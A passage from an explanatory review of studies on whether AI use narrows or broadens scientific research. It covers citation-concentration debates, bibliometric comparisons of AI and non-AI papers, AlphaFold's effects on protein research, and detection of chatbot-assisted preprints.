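*Science* printed several letters in January 2009. In *Literature Citations in the Internet Era*, Gingras, Larivière and Archambault (2009) wrote that Evans's data did not justify his conclusions. According to the physics blog Backreaction (2009), K. Brad Wray suggested that a narrower focus might be a good sign, because relatively few papers influence later research and scientists may be spending less time on irrelevant ones.

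The most damaging reply came from the economists Mark McCabe and Christopher Snyder. Their paper *Does Online Availability Increase Citations?* (2015) examined whether putting economics and business journals online changed how often people cited their articles. According to The Scholarly Kitchen (2011), a blog about academic publishing, the data covered nearly 260,000 articles published in 100 journals between 1956 and 2005.

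Better articles may come online earlier, and they attract more citations wherever they appear. When McCabe and Snyder controlled for article quality, the very large effects found in earlier studies disappeared. One archive, JSTOR, still increased citations by around 10%, but there was no overall effect. The Scholarly Kitchen reported that McCabe and Snyder's analysis also refuted Evans's claim that online access concentrates citations on a smaller number of recent articles.

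Evans had controlled for stable differences between journals and between subfields, but those controls cannot remove differences between articles in the same journal. McCabe and Snyder's result is therefore a strong reason to doubt the 2008 estimates. It doesn't settle the matter for the natural sciences, because economists publish more slowly and may search the literature differently.

### Reading the figures for AI papers

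The dispute is a reason to treat the gap between AI and non-AI papers separately from the trend in science as a whole, because citations to AI papers can be more unequal than others while citations in general continue to spread out. The gap of 0.064 is a difference of about 9%, larger than the 5% to 8% fall in the overall coefficient over four decades. But inequality among AI papers cannot have affected the overall coefficient much so far, because they make up only 0.75% of the collection and would account for about 1.5% of all citations even if they received twice as many per paper as others.

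Differences in quality may be harder to control for with AI than they were with online journals. Researchers can compare the same article before and after it goes online, because its content stays much the same, but a paper that uses AI has no earlier version written without it. The closest substitute would be to match AI papers with others from the same journal, year and subfield, by authors with similar citation records, and to count five years of citations for every paper, including those with none. If the AI papers still had a coefficient several points higher, age, field and journal prestige would be unlikely explanations.

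## Other large studies of papers that use AI

Several other teams have compared AI papers with the rest of the literature, using their own classifiers and measures. As a group, AI papers again appear to cover a narrower range of topics, but individually they usually score higher for novelty.

### A count of topics in 46 fields

*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) comes closest to repeating the topic comparison without embeddings. It covers 227.9 million works from OpenAlex published between 1960 and 2024, including books, dissertations and preprints. Its 46 fields include computer science, engineering, the social sciences and the humanities, all of which Hao and colleagues left out.

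They also identified AI papers differently. A language model, Qwen-2.5-7B, first copied the sentences in each abstract that describe methods. It then listed the methods in those sentences and judged whether any involved AI. This is meant to exclude papers that discuss AI without using it, such as essays on the ethics of chatbots.

Five people checked 911 abstracts, with three reading each one. The model had a precision of 83.0% and a recall of 96.2% against their agreed labels. About a third of the sample came from abstracts the model had labelled as using AI, so the precision should roughly hold for the full collection, meaning about one flagged paper in six would not use AI. Castro-Torres and colleagues state that missed AI papers outnumbered false alarms by about seven to one, and conclude that they are unlikely to have overestimated AI use. But when precision is lower than recall, false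 alarms must outnumber misses, so they seem to have switched the two figures.

The readers came from engineering, the social sciences and the life sciences, and they often disagreed about what counts as AI. Their agreement was 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha. Hao and colleagues' annotators, whose training was much more alike, reached 0.964 on Fleiss's kappa, a similar measure. The samples and instructions also differed, but the gap supports the suspicion that shared training explains some of the annotators' near-perfect agreement.

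Castro-Torres and colleagues also ran their method on the full texts of 347,522 papers in the journal *PLOS ONE*, to see how much AI use the abstracts leave out.

| Domain | AI share of works that report a method, 2024 | *PLOS ONE*: AI found in the abstract | *PLOS ONE*: AI found in the full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences and engineering | 10.7% | 5.0% | 17.0% |
| Life sciences | 4.4% | 1.6% | 7.1% |
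| Health sciences | 3.8% | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| Social sciences and humanities | 2.8% | 2.4% | 11.2% |

Overall, the full texts yielded more than three times as many AI papers as the abstracts. Nobody checked the full-text labels for false positives, so the true ratio may be lower. Still, relying on abstracts clearly misses many papers that use AI in passing, and those papers may cover a different range of topics.

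To measure diversity, Castro-Torres and colleagues found the five most common topics in each group of papers within a field and calculated the share of the group's papers on those topics. In most fields, the share was about 20 percentage points higher for AI papers. It hardly differed between papers with other methods and papers without any reported method. The gap was smaller in computer science, education, nursing, and agricultural and biological sciences, but AI papers had the higher share in every field. AI papers also had lower entropy across all topics.

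This result is much easier to understand than a 4.63% shorter distance in an embedding space, and one paper far from the rest can't determine it. The unequal sizes of the groups probably matter little. If a field had 150 topics and 5,000 AI papers, each equally likely to be on any topic, the five largest topics would have about 4.6% of the papers by chance, rather than the 3.3% expected from an even split. That difference of 1.3 points is far smaller than a gap of 20 points.

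The topics are a bigger problem, because some of them are partly defined by method. OpenAlex has topics called "Machine Learning in Materials Science" and "Radiomics and Machine Learning in Medical Imaging". Suppose that among a field's other papers, the top five topics hold 20% and the top four hold 17%. AI papers cover the same mix of subjects, but OpenAlex's software assigns 28% of them to a machine-learning topic. Their top five topics would then hold 28% plus 17% of the remaining 72%, or about 40%. The whole 20-point gap would come from how the software classifies papers. The shared-vocabulary objection to the *Nature* study therefore applies to topic counts too. Leaving out the topics that name a method would show how much of the gap remains.

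The topic shares are also raw percentages that pool about two decades of papers. The researchers adjusted their other comparisons for publication year, language and type of work, but not this one. AI papers are mostly recent, so any recently popular subject could raise their topic concentration, whether or not AI attracted scientists to it.

According to Castro-Torres and colleagues, a 2024 study by Duede and colleagues found that papers with AI terms in their titles and abstracts are more alike than other papers. The same objection about vocabulary applies more directly to that study because it used embeddings.

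### Citations to other fields

AI papers might cover few topics but still connect distant fields. Castro-Torres and colleagues measured interdisciplinarity by whether a paper cites at least one work from outside its own field, counting computer science separately. Almost 75% of AI papers cite computer science, compared with under 30% of other papers. The two groups are about equally likely to cite work from the remaining outside fields, except in a few medical fields, such as cardiology and surgery, where AI papers do so more often.

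So AI papers do not seem more isolated than others, but their extra connections are mostly to one field. The measure is coarse, because a biology paper with one reference to chemistry counts the same as one with thirty. Comparing the number of fields in each reference list, or the share of references to each field, would be more informative.

The computer science figure also suggests that shared citations, which can place papers closer together in the SPECTER 2.0 space, could affect a large majority of AI papers.

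Castro-Torres and colleagues also found that AI papers are more likely to be cited. In every field except education, more than half of them received a citation within three years. In most fields, that share was over 20 percentage points higher than for papers that report no method, though in energy research more than 60% of papers in every group were cited. The researchers call the citation advantage "unwarranted", but they did not measure the papers' quality, so they can't tell whether AI papers deserve the extra citations.

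### Novelty in references and phrases

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026), by Liangping Ding, Cornelia Lawson and Philip Shapira of the University of Manchester, gives a more favourable picture. They compared 697,551 AI papers with 430,165 other papers from 2004 to 2024, all journal articles or conference papers in OpenAlex. They searched for AI keywords, used a language-model classifier to remove false matches, and dropped papers that only discuss AI. They sorted the rest by how scientists used AI. "Tool" papers apply an existing model, "adaptation" papers modify one for a particular problem, and "foundational" papers develop new AI methods.

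Ding and colleagues measured novelty in two ways. Recombinant novelty is high when a paper's references combine journals that scientists rarely cite together, and a paper counts as novel if it ranks in the top 10% of its field. A paper has object novelty if its title or abstract introduces a new phrase that at least one later paper uses. The table gives the difference between AI and non-AI papers in percentage points, adjusted for field, year and other characteristics.

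| | Unusual combination of journals | New phrase |
|---|---|---|
| All AI papers | +16.1 | +5.0 |
| Tool | +19.1 | +2.3 |
| Adaptation | +12.0 | +10.2 |
| Foundational | +10.3 | +7.3 |

The results in the first column are less impressive than they look, because a biologist who uses a vision algorithm to study cells will cite both computer vision and cell biology, an unusual combination whatever the biologist discovers. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain much of the result for tool papers. This explanation also fits the finding that most AI papers cite computer science.

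Without the adjustments, the result for new phrases reversed, and AI papers were slightly less likely than others to introduce one (20.6% against 22.4%). One possible explanation is that AI papers are newer, so other scientists have had less time to reuse their phrases. Comparing papers from the same year removes that disadvantage. Raw comparisons, including the 20-point gap in topics, can therefore be quite misleading.

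The researchers also combined novelty and citations into a measure of creativity. They ranked papers from 1 to 100 on each, averaged the two ranks, and called the top 10% highly creative. AI papers were 4.9 to 11.6 percentage points more likely to qualify, depending on the kind of novelty and how long citations had to accumulate. However, because the ranks are averaged, a heavily cited paper can qualify with only moderate novelty, so AI papers' citation advantage contributes to their creativity scores.

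The study's design does not separate AI's effect from selection. Ding and colleagues used probit models, which estimate how a paper's characteristics change the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. They adjusted for publication year, type of publication, the numbers of authors, institutions and countries, and the number of references or, for new phrases, the total number of phrases. But two papers that match on all of these can still differ in topic, and one may have much more inventive authors. The adjustment for field uses only seven broad categories, so ecology and particle physics both count as "natural sciences". If AI is common in topics where unusual combinations are normal, the difference between topics will appear in the models as an effect of AI.

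### Novelty across 80 fields

Bianchini, Di Girolamo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025), a working paper for the European Commission. They studied about 3 million papers in 80 fields, published from 2000 to 2022. They counted a paper as an AI paper if OpenAlex had tagged it with artificial intelligence, machine learning or one of more than 400 related concepts. About 35% of the papers met this test, and many of the fields were chosen because AI was common there, so the sample does not represent science as a whole.

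After adjustment for field, year, team size and other features, AI papers had about 8% higher odds of introducing a new word, 12% higher odds of introducing a new phrase, and 22% higher odds of combining two phrases for the first time. Some of the new words are names of software, and Bianchini and colleagues give the example of DeepDTA, a program that predicts how strongly drugs bind to their targets. Scientists who build a model normally name it, and the name counts as a new word if even one later paper uses it. A biologist who finds a new behaviour in a known protein may not need a new word.

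Their fifth measure, which is closer to the one in the *Nature* study, is the distance in an embedding space between each paper and the most similar paper of the previous five years. The distance was larger for AI papers, but only by 0.005 on a scale where identical papers are at 0 and unrelated ones near 1. Even this small gap goes against a simple version of the shared-vocabulary objection, which predicts that AI papers lie closer to earlier papers.

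The results varied widely between fields. AI papers were more novel in cancer imaging and drug targeting, but showed little or no advantage in areas such as project estimation. The advantage in new words and phrases was larger in fields where papers typically combine references from unrelated areas. Bianchini and colleagues suggest that AI helps most where knowledge is fragmented. They acknowledge that their results are correlations, since inventive teams may be more likely to adopt AI.

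AI papers in this sample received about 3% more citations a year than comparable papers, while Hao and colleagues, who did not make similar adjustments, found a difference of 98.7%. The two studies also cover different fields and define AI differently, so the adjustments may not explain the whole discrepancy. Still, the smaller estimate is a further reason to doubt that AI itself doubles a paper's citations.

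Papers can each be novel even if, as a group, they cover a narrow range of topics. Suppose ten teams each use a vision algorithm to find tumours in a different kind of scan. Each paper cites an unusual mix of computer science and oncology and introduces the name of a new program, so all ten score well for novelty, even though they are all about finding tumours in scans. Neither of these studies measured how much AI papers differ from one another, so neither contradicts the claim that they cover a narrower range. Much the same applies to grant proposals. Another paper titled *Artificial Intelligence in Science* (Hosseinioun, Uzzi and Fosse, 2026) found that projects with AI involve a broader set of tasks, but scientists can carry out many tasks on one narrow topic.

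An older study, Furman and Teodoridis (2020), comes closer to a causal test because it concerns a change that AI brought about, not just a difference between two groups of papers. Microsoft sold the Kinect, a motion-sensing camera with AI software, for video games, and it unexpectedly gave researchers a cheap tool. According to Bianchini and colleagues, the study found that the Kinect increased both the output and the diversity of research in computer science and electrical engineering. It covers only one tool, in two fields that the *Nature* study excludes.

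### Whole disciplines over time

None of these comparisons shows whether science as a whole has narrowed. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the full texts of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. About half were physics, mathematics and computer science preprints from arXiv, and the rest were health and life science papers from PubMed Central. They measured how different the papers in each discipline were from one another in each year, without separating AI papers from others.

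Bekkerman and colleagues compared papers using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which measures how much two papers differ in how often they use each word. It is 0 if both papers use every word in the same proportion and 1 if they share no words. If one paper's words were half "enzyme" and half "folding", and a second paper's were half "enzyme" and half "tumour", the distance would be 0.71. They averaged the distance over pairs of papers, first using all words and then only scientific terms.

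Diversity stayed almost flat in physics and mathematics. In computer science it fell steadily throughout the period, though slightly more slowly after 2021. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the fall to researchers concentrating on deep learning and generative AI. This is the clearest sign of narrowing in an entire discipline, but the *Nature* study leaves out computer science.

In the health and life sciences, diversity seemed to fall faster after 2022, just as chatbots arrived. Much of the fall came from standard passages on licences, data sharing and each author's role. Removing 105 common phrases of this kind made the trend in scientific terms much flatter. Abstracts contain less of this standard text, so the same thing would not happen in the *Nature* study. Still, shared wording did make papers in this case look more alike than their subjects were.

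The flat lines for physics and mathematics are good evidence against a large narrowing, but a small one could easily go unnoticed. Suppose 10% of a discipline's papers use AI and are 5% closer to one another than other papers are. Only 1% of all pairs consist of two AI papers, so the average distance would fall by just 0.05%.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Papers | What counts as an AI paper | Measure | Result |
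|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | Six natural sciences, 1980–2025 | Title and abstract resemble papers in AI venues | Distance from the centre to the most remote paper; entropy | AI papers narrower |
| Castro-Torres and colleagues | 46 fields, 1960–2024 | A language model finds an AI method in the abstract | Share of papers on the top five topics; entropy | AI papers narrower |
| Ding and colleagues | All fields, 2004–2024 | Keywords, then a classifier; discussion papers removed | Unusual pairs of journals; new phrases | AI papers more novel |
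| Bianchini and colleagues | 80 fields, 2000–2022 | OpenAlex concept tags | New words and phrases; distance from earlier work | AI papers more novel, with large differences between fields |
| Bekkerman and colleagues | Five disciplines, 2015–2025 | No separate AI group | Average distance between papers in the same year | Flat in physics and mathematics, falling in computer science |

The choice of measure explains most of the disagreement. Both studies that measured how spread out a group of papers was found AI papers narrower, while both that scored papers individually found them more novel. Both results can arise when scientists in different areas all cite computer science. Their papers may move closer together in an embedding space, while each paper's reference list looks more unusual for its field.

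The direction of the results depends less on the field. Castro-Torres and colleagues found that topics were more concentrated in all 46 fields, and Ding and colleagues found that AI papers' advantage in creativity persisted when they left out computer science. The size of the differences does vary by field, and Bianchini and colleagues found some fields where the advantage in novelty disappeared.

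The time period is unlikely to explain why the studies disagree, because they cover many of the same years. Most of their AI papers also predate the widespread use of chatbots in research.

The two studies that found narrowing are not fully independent. Hao and colleagues and Castro-Torres and colleagues both drew their papers from OpenAlex, relied on its software to sort them into disciplines or topics, and identified AI from abstracts. They used different classifiers and very different measures, so neither the BERT classifier nor a few outlying papers is likely to have produced the whole result. But neither study rules out shared vocabulary as the explanation.

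## AlphaFold and research on little-studied proteins

AlphaFold is the leading example of an AI tool that may have widened a field. Conor Griffin of Google DeepMind, who objected that shared vocabulary makes AI papers look alike, also cited a study of how biologists use AlphaFold, and three other teams have examined it. There is good evidence that AlphaFold drew biologists towards neglected proteins, but the teams disagree about whether it also drew scientists who determine protein structures by experiment towards them.

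### What AlphaFold predicts

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Scientists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment can take years and cost $100,000 or more. They know the sequences of hundreds of millions of proteins but have solved about 130,000 distinct structures, which they deposit in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank.

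AlphaFold 2, the version in these studies, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. According to *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026), it learned from experimental structures, the sequences of related proteins, and its own most confident predictions. Related sequences contain statistical patterns that indicate which amino acids lie close together in the folded chain. In a 2020 competition, the program's predictions scored almost 90 out of 100 on average, which made them about as accurate as experimental results. Until 2016, winners had rarely scored above 40.

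DeepMind released AlphaFold and 365,000 predicted structures in July 2021. It added 560,000 that December and had published more than 200 million by July 2022. Each prediction has a confidence score from 0 to 100. Hill and Stein (2026) point out in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that biologists had not expected such a large advance, so they are unlikely to have changed their plans beforehand. This makes comparing research before and after the release more informative.

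### The study that DeepMind funded

Griffin cited *AI in Science: Emerging Evidence from AlphaFold 2* (2025), by David Ampudia Vicente and George Richardson. They carried out the study for the Innovation Growth Lab with funding from DeepMind, as Griffin disclosed. The lab "retained full control of the methodology, analysis and report", according to its *Impacts of AI in Science*, though DeepMind had an obvious interest in the result.

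Ampudia Vicente and Richardson followed researchers and laboratories from 2018 to early 2025 and recorded when each first cited AlphaFold 2 or work building on it. They compared these researchers and laboratories with structural biologists in general and with three groups of scientists who cited other prominent advances from the same period: other AI methods, ways of predicting proteins without AI, and other work in structural biology.

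They matched AlphaFold users with other researchers by earlier publications, discipline, location and COVID-19 research, then compared how the two groups changed over time. For example, if AlphaFold users went from four structures a year to seven while matched researchers went from four to five, the estimated effect of AlphaFold would be two extra structures a year, not three.

| Difference from structural biologists in general | Researchers | Laboratories |
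|---|---|---|
| Structures submitted to the archive | +45.3% | +26.8% |
| Different proteins with a submitted structure | +44.6% | +32.1% |
| First structures of a protein | +48.8% | +44.3% |
| Odds that a structure has a new fold | +52.7% | +44.5% |

Google DeepMind (2025) presents this as an increase of over 40% in novel structures. That is accurate, but the scientists also submitted far more structures of proteins that others had already solved. The share of first structures, calculated from the second and third rows, rose by only about 3% for researchers and 9% for laboratories. If one protein in five had previously been new to the archive, the share would now be about 21% for researchers and 22% for laboratories. Most of the increase therefore came from higher output, and a small part from a shift towards unsolved proteins.

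The result for folds is better evidence of a change in direction because it concerns the kind of structure rather than the number. A fold is the overall arrangement of the protein chain, and the researchers counted one as new if it differed enough from every earlier structure. If 5% of structures had a new fold before, a 52.7% increase in the odds would raise that to 7.4%. Most structures were still familiar, and their average similarity to earlier ones fell by only 1.7% for laboratories. There was no consistent move towards proteins from rarer species.

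Scientists may also have used AlphaFold because of the protein they had already chosen. A scientist about to study an unfamiliar protein has more reason to consult and cite a prediction than one working on a protein with a known structure. Matching scientists on their past work cannot remove this problem. The comparison with other advances helps a little, because researchers who cited those advances mostly showed no clear increase in experimental output. A general eagerness to try new methods is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

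Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, whose study Griffin cited against the narrowing claim, acknowledge that they cannot establish strict causation or rule out a streetlight effect.

### Biologists who use the structures

Hill and Stein largely avoided the selection problem by comparing proteins instead of scientists. Their sample was 546,646 proteins from a curated database. About 8% already had an experimental structure, so AlphaFold's prediction added little to what scientists knew about them. For the other 92%, AlphaFold supplied a structure for the first time. If structures influence what biologists study, research on these newly predicted proteins should have grown relative to research on those that already had a structure.

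Hill and Stein left out papers that report structures and counted papers on matters such as a protein's function or its role in disease. Before the AlphaFold release, research on proteins with and without solved structures had followed similar trends. From 2022 to 2024, research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to the solved ones, depending on how Hill and Stein counted papers about several proteins. By 2024 the difference was 35% to 40%.

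Hill and Stein's averages imply that unsolved proteins accounted for about 44% of these papers from 2017 to 2020, counting each paper once. Their middle estimate, a relative increase of 22%, would raise that share to about 49%. This is a substantial shift, but about half of the research would still be on a small group of well-known proteins.

One of their examples concerns fertilisation in zebrafish. Biologists knew that Bouncer, a protein on the egg, was essential, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's predicted structure of Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction, led them to suspect that it was one of three sperm proteins that together bind to Bouncer. Their experiments supported the idea.

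The gain is only relative, because the number of papers per year in the database fell for both groups, by about 39% for solved proteins and 26% for unsolved ones. Curators take time to add recent papers, which may explain much of the fall. If they also gave priority to papers on poorly understood proteins, some of the apparent shift would reflect their choices rather than a change in what biologists study.

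Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, used software to find gene names in titles and abstracts, then compared papers that probably used structural information with papers that did not. By 2025, the share of papers about genes without an experimental structure was 5.2 percentage points higher in the first group than expected from the comparison. Research on human genes that an earlier study had identified as neglected also rose, by 29% relative to its 2020 level. Two teams using different data therefore found a shift in the same direction.

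In early drug research, Hill and Stein counted tests of whether small molecules bind to particular proteins and found no clear shift towards the unsolved ones, although the estimate was imprecise. They suggest that scientists need to learn more about what a protein does before trying to make a drug for it.

### Scientists who determine structures

The evidence on experimental work conflicts. Hill and Stein found that scientists kept depositing structures at almost the same rate after AlphaFold's release. If scientists had stopped working on proteins that AlphaFold predicts well, the proteins they solved should have had lower confidence scores, but the average fell by only about one point. But Qian (2026), according to Hill and Stein, found a shift away from very well-predicted proteins when comparing proteins of the same narrow class.

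AlphaFold made the structures of unfamiliar proteins easier to solve. Scientists using the most common experimental technique usually start from the known structure of a similar protein. When there isn't one, they can start from an AlphaFold prediction instead. By early 2024, these predictions were the starting point for more than half of the structures without a similar predecessor and about 10% of the others. Both figures cover only structures that scientists solved from a starting model and for which they reported that model.

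Sun and colleagues found signs that this helped widen the field. They examined 245,396 deposited structures and classified a protein as novel if nobody had solved the structure of a close relative more than a year earlier. The novel share had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. After AlphaFold's release the decline stopped, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the old trend.

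Much of the estimated gain depends on assuming that trend would have continued in a straight line, although a falling share must level off eventually. However, a general levelling off would not easily explain why the decline stopped mainly among proteins that AlphaFold predicted with confidence. Sun and colleagues note that laboratories were also reopening after the pandemic, so they do not claim to have isolated AlphaFold's effect.

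Mohnen and Gans reached nearly the opposite conclusion. For 530,495 proteins, they measured how much of each chain AlphaFold predicted with high confidence, then compared how experimental work changed on well-predicted and poorly predicted proteins. For a protein whose entire chain was predicted with high confidence, deposits rose by 41%, and follow-up deposits on proteins already in the archive rose by 64%. The number of first structures did not increase, and the proteins they described became more similar to proteins with known structures.

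Suppose scientists had deposited 64 follow-up structures and 36 first structures. If follow-ups rose 64% to 105 and first structures stayed at 36, first structures would fall from 36% of the total to 26% (36 of 141).

Mohnen and Gans's explanation is that AlphaFold provides a protein's basic shape, which is much of what a first experiment would have revealed. Knowing that shape makes it easier to study how the protein moves or binds to a drug, which AlphaFold 2 does not predict well. Deposits of structures showing this movement or binding increased, while structures from new protein families and with new folds became less common. Later AI systems will learn from these data, so they could have more detail on familiar proteins but fewer examples of unfamiliar ones.

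Mohnen and Gans may disagree with Sun and colleagues partly because the two teams counted different things. If a laboratory deposits one protein bound to 30 different drugs on the same day, Sun and colleagues treat the 30 structures as a single project, while a count of deposits could include them as 30 follow-ups. But this difference in counting would not explain why Mohnen and Gans found fewer structures from new families, so the disagreement is probably real.

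| Study | What the researchers compared | Experiments on structures | Other biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampudia Vicente and Richardson | Scientists who cite AlphaFold and others | Much more output, with a modest tilt towards new proteins | Not measured by whether a protein was little studied |
| Hill and Stein | Proteins with and without an earlier structure | Little change | Towards unsolved proteins |
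| Sun and colleagues | Trends before and after the release | Decline in novelty stopped | Towards unsolved and neglected genes |
| Mohnen and Gans | Well-predicted and poorly predicted proteins | Towards proteins already solved or close to them | Not measured |

The case that AlphaFold widened research is therefore fairly strong for biologists who use protein structures and weak for scientists who produce them. A free prediction makes an unfamiliar protein more attractive to biologists who need its structure, but it can remove the main reason for structure producers to study that protein.

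### Why the *Nature* result can also be true

Bazzichi and colleagues contrast Hill and Stein's result with the narrower topic range of AI papers in the *Nature* study. The two results do not contradict each other. Hao and colleagues compared papers that present AI as a method with all other papers, while Hill and Stein studied how the release of one tool changed research on proteins, regardless of who did the research or how they described it.

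Many of the papers that AlphaFold influenced probably count as non-AI papers in the *Nature* study, because biologists who look up a predicted structure seldom mention it in the abstract. Hill and Stein found that only about 2% of protein papers cited AlphaFold by 2024, but they suspect this understates AlphaFold's use because scientists do not always cite it. Sun and colleagues found that the share was 20.5% among new experimental structures.

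Moving these papers into the AI group might not close the 4.63% gap. Protein research is a small part of the six disciplines, and a measure that depends on the most remote papers might not reflect a shift within that research. Leaving these papers out matters more for interpretation, because the *Nature* result provides little evidence about scientists who use a finished prediction as they would a reference book.

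AlphaFold also shows that a tool trained on abundant data doesn't have to confine scientists to topics with abundant data. Its average confidence was nearly the same for proteins that already had an experimental structure (87.8) as for those that didn't (87.5). It had learned patterns from the first group that also apply to the second. It still works best when scientists have sequenced many related proteins, but sequences, unlike structures, were not scarce.

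Sun and colleagues use a simple model in which scientists choose projects based on their chance of success, value and cost. Suppose a familiar protein offers an 80% chance of a result worth 1, and an unfamiliar one a 10% chance of a result worth 5, at the same cost. The expected values are 0.8 and 0.5, so the scientist chooses the familiar protein. If AI raises the chances to 88% and 30%, the expected values become 0.88 and 1.5, and the scientist switches. If AI raises only the familiar protein's chance, that protein becomes even more attractive.

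The scientist's choice therefore depends more on where a tool helps most than on its average accuracy. The model leaves out the effect that Mohnen and Gans emphasise, which is that a prediction can also make the experimental result less valuable. If the prediction cut the value of a first structure from 5 to 2, the unfamiliar protein would be worth only 0.6 and the scientist would stay with the familiar one.

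### How far the example extends

AlphaFold had unusual advantages. Structural biologists had spent five decades building a public archive of protein structures in a standard format, and a regular competition tested predictions against structures the entrants had not seen. Many fields depended on knowing protein structures. DeepMind then released its predictions for free, with a confidence score for each, so biologists could use them without training a model or owning powerful computers. Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding* describes AlphaFold as "narrow" AI suited to a bottleneck with many possible solutions and good training data, and contrasts it with general tools such as language models.

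Few of the AI papers in the *Nature* study resemble AlphaFold, since a model fitted to one dataset may be of little use to anyone without similar data. Researchers also chose to study AlphaFold because it was already famous, and the effects of a Nobel-winning tool are a poor guide to those of the average AI tool.

AlphaFold seems to be an exception even within structural biology. When Ampudia Vicente and Richardson applied the same method to other prominent AI tools in the field, they found no clear increase in first structures of proteins for individual researchers.

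## Chatbots in papers, grant proposals and research ideas

In the typical AI paper in the *Nature* study, a scientist trained a model on a dataset. But scientists can ask a chatbot to find references, polish a grant proposal or suggest a hypothesis even on topics without abundant data. If chatbots narrow science, the likelier reason is that many scientists take advice from a few similar models.

### Papers from 2023 onward

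Hao and colleagues repeated their analysis on the 4,797,614 papers in their collection that date from 2023 or later and found results in the same direction. They caution that these results may be less statistically significant because the record is short, and describe them as a starting point for future research. They could not repeat the career analysis because too little time has passed to see which junior scientists come to lead a team.

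A short period of data would not by itself weaken the result on topic range, because the samples are the same size however many papers the collection holds. If there were enough AI papers to sample and the gap became less significant, the AI and non-AI samples must have overlapped more than they did over the full period.

The bigger limitation is that the test looks at AI papers from a period without separating out those that used language models, which were still less common than support vector machines in the AI papers of 2025. Hao and colleagues also found that growth in the share of AI papers didn't accelerate until some time after ChatGPT's release, so the first part of the period probably contains little research that used generative AI. They had already extracted the names of methods from the abstracts, so they could have compared the papers that mention a language model with the rest.

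The study counts most chatbot-assisted papers as non-AI papers. If chatbots were making all papers more alike, the AI and non-AI groups would both narrow, and the gap between them might not change. Studying the effect of chatbots therefore requires another way to find out who used one.

### Detecting a chatbot from its wording

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues looked for signs of language model use in the wording of abstracts. They studied 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024: about 1.2 million from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 221,000 from bioRxiv (biology) and 676,000 from SSRN (mainly social sciences, law and the humanities).

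They first measured how often each word appeared in abstracts from before 2023, when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT. Then they had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, rewrite those abstracts and measured the word frequencies again. Comparing the two shows which words a language model favours.

Suppose a word appears in 1% of sentences that people wrote and in 11% of sentences that the model rewrote. If 3% of the sentences in a new collection contain the word, the best estimate is that a model was used to write or edit 20% of them, because 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 11% = 3%. One word is far too little evidence to judge a single abstract, so the method combines many words and finds the share of model-assisted sentences that best fits all of them.

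Kusumegi and colleagues counted an author as a language model user from the first month in which one of their abstracts scored above a threshold. They acknowledge that this method misses people who heavily edit the model's output and can't identify which co-author used the model. It also provides little evidence about scientists who use a chatbot for reading or coding but write their own abstracts.

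### What users of language models read and cite

Kusumegi and colleagues asked whether language models lead scientists to the same famous papers or to neglected ones. One of their two kinds of evidence was a record of 246 million views and downloads of arXiv papers, which shows whether a reader arrived from Google or Bing. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, the first widely used search tool with a language model. The researchers compared how reading changed among Bing and Google users after the release.

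The other was a set of 101.6 million citations in the preprints. They used it to compare how authors' reference lists changed after the first sign that they had used a language model with how the lists changed for authors who showed no such sign.

| | Works that Bing users opened | Works that language-model users cited |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 26.3% higher rate | 11.9% more likely |
| Age | 0.18 years younger | 0.379 years younger |
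| Citations the works already had | Fewer | 2.34% lower |

Neither result supports the fear that language models steer scientists towards classic papers. The evidence from Bing is particularly useful because Microsoft chose when to release Bing Chat, so the timing didn't depend on what any scientist was working on. It still has weaknesses, because Bing Chat may have attracted new kinds of readers to Bing, and many Bing users would have kept using the ordinary search box.

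The difference in citations may reflect only the age of the cited works. If a typical cited work were eight years old and had collected citations at a steady rate, one that was 0.379 years younger would have about 5% fewer. That is more than the 2.34% difference, so language-model users could be citing newer works without citing more obscure ones. Kusumegi and colleagues do not mention adjusting for age in their main text. The increase in citations to books was unclear at SSRN, although social scientists and humanities scholars rely heavily on books.

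Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that the method for dating a scientist's first use of a chatbot can create an apparent rise in output where none exists. Suppose a scientist posts either two papers or none each month, with equal probability, and a detector flags one paper in ten at random. The scientist averages one paper a month throughout. But the months before the first flag contain no flagged papers, so a disproportionate number of them have no papers at all. The average for those months is 0.90, and output seems to rise by about 12% after the first flag.

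Renault and colleagues found such a rise in real arXiv records when they flagged papers at random, when they flagged them by neutral keywords, and when they used only years before ChatGPT. This casts doubt on the claim by Kusumegi and colleagues that language model use is associated with 36% to 60% more preprints, depending on the archive. The dispute continues in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026), which examines the same selection problem and defends the association.

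The criticism applies less directly to citations, because posting more papers in a month does not make the works they cite more recent. But a scientist who moves to a new subject may start using different words and citing different works at the same time. The detector could misclassify that change as the start of chatbot use.

More importantly for the question of narrowing, Kusumegi and colleagues' three measures describe each scientist's references separately. Suppose two scientists each cite three old articles, with no article on both lists. Both then start using the same chatbot and cite the same book and the same two recent, little-known articles. Each list is now more varied by all three measures, but together the scientists cite three works instead of six. The researchers could check for this with the citations they already have, by measuring how much different users' reference lists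 overlap before and after they adopt the chatbot.

### References that models suggest

Researchers who ask models for references directly get a different result. In a 2025 paper, *Large language models reflect human citation patterns with a heightened citation bias*, Andres Algaba and colleagues concluded that models share scientists' preference for citing well-known papers, but to a greater degree. They followed it that year with *How deep do large language models internalize scientific literature and citation practices?*, which has since appeared in *Quantitative Science Studies*.

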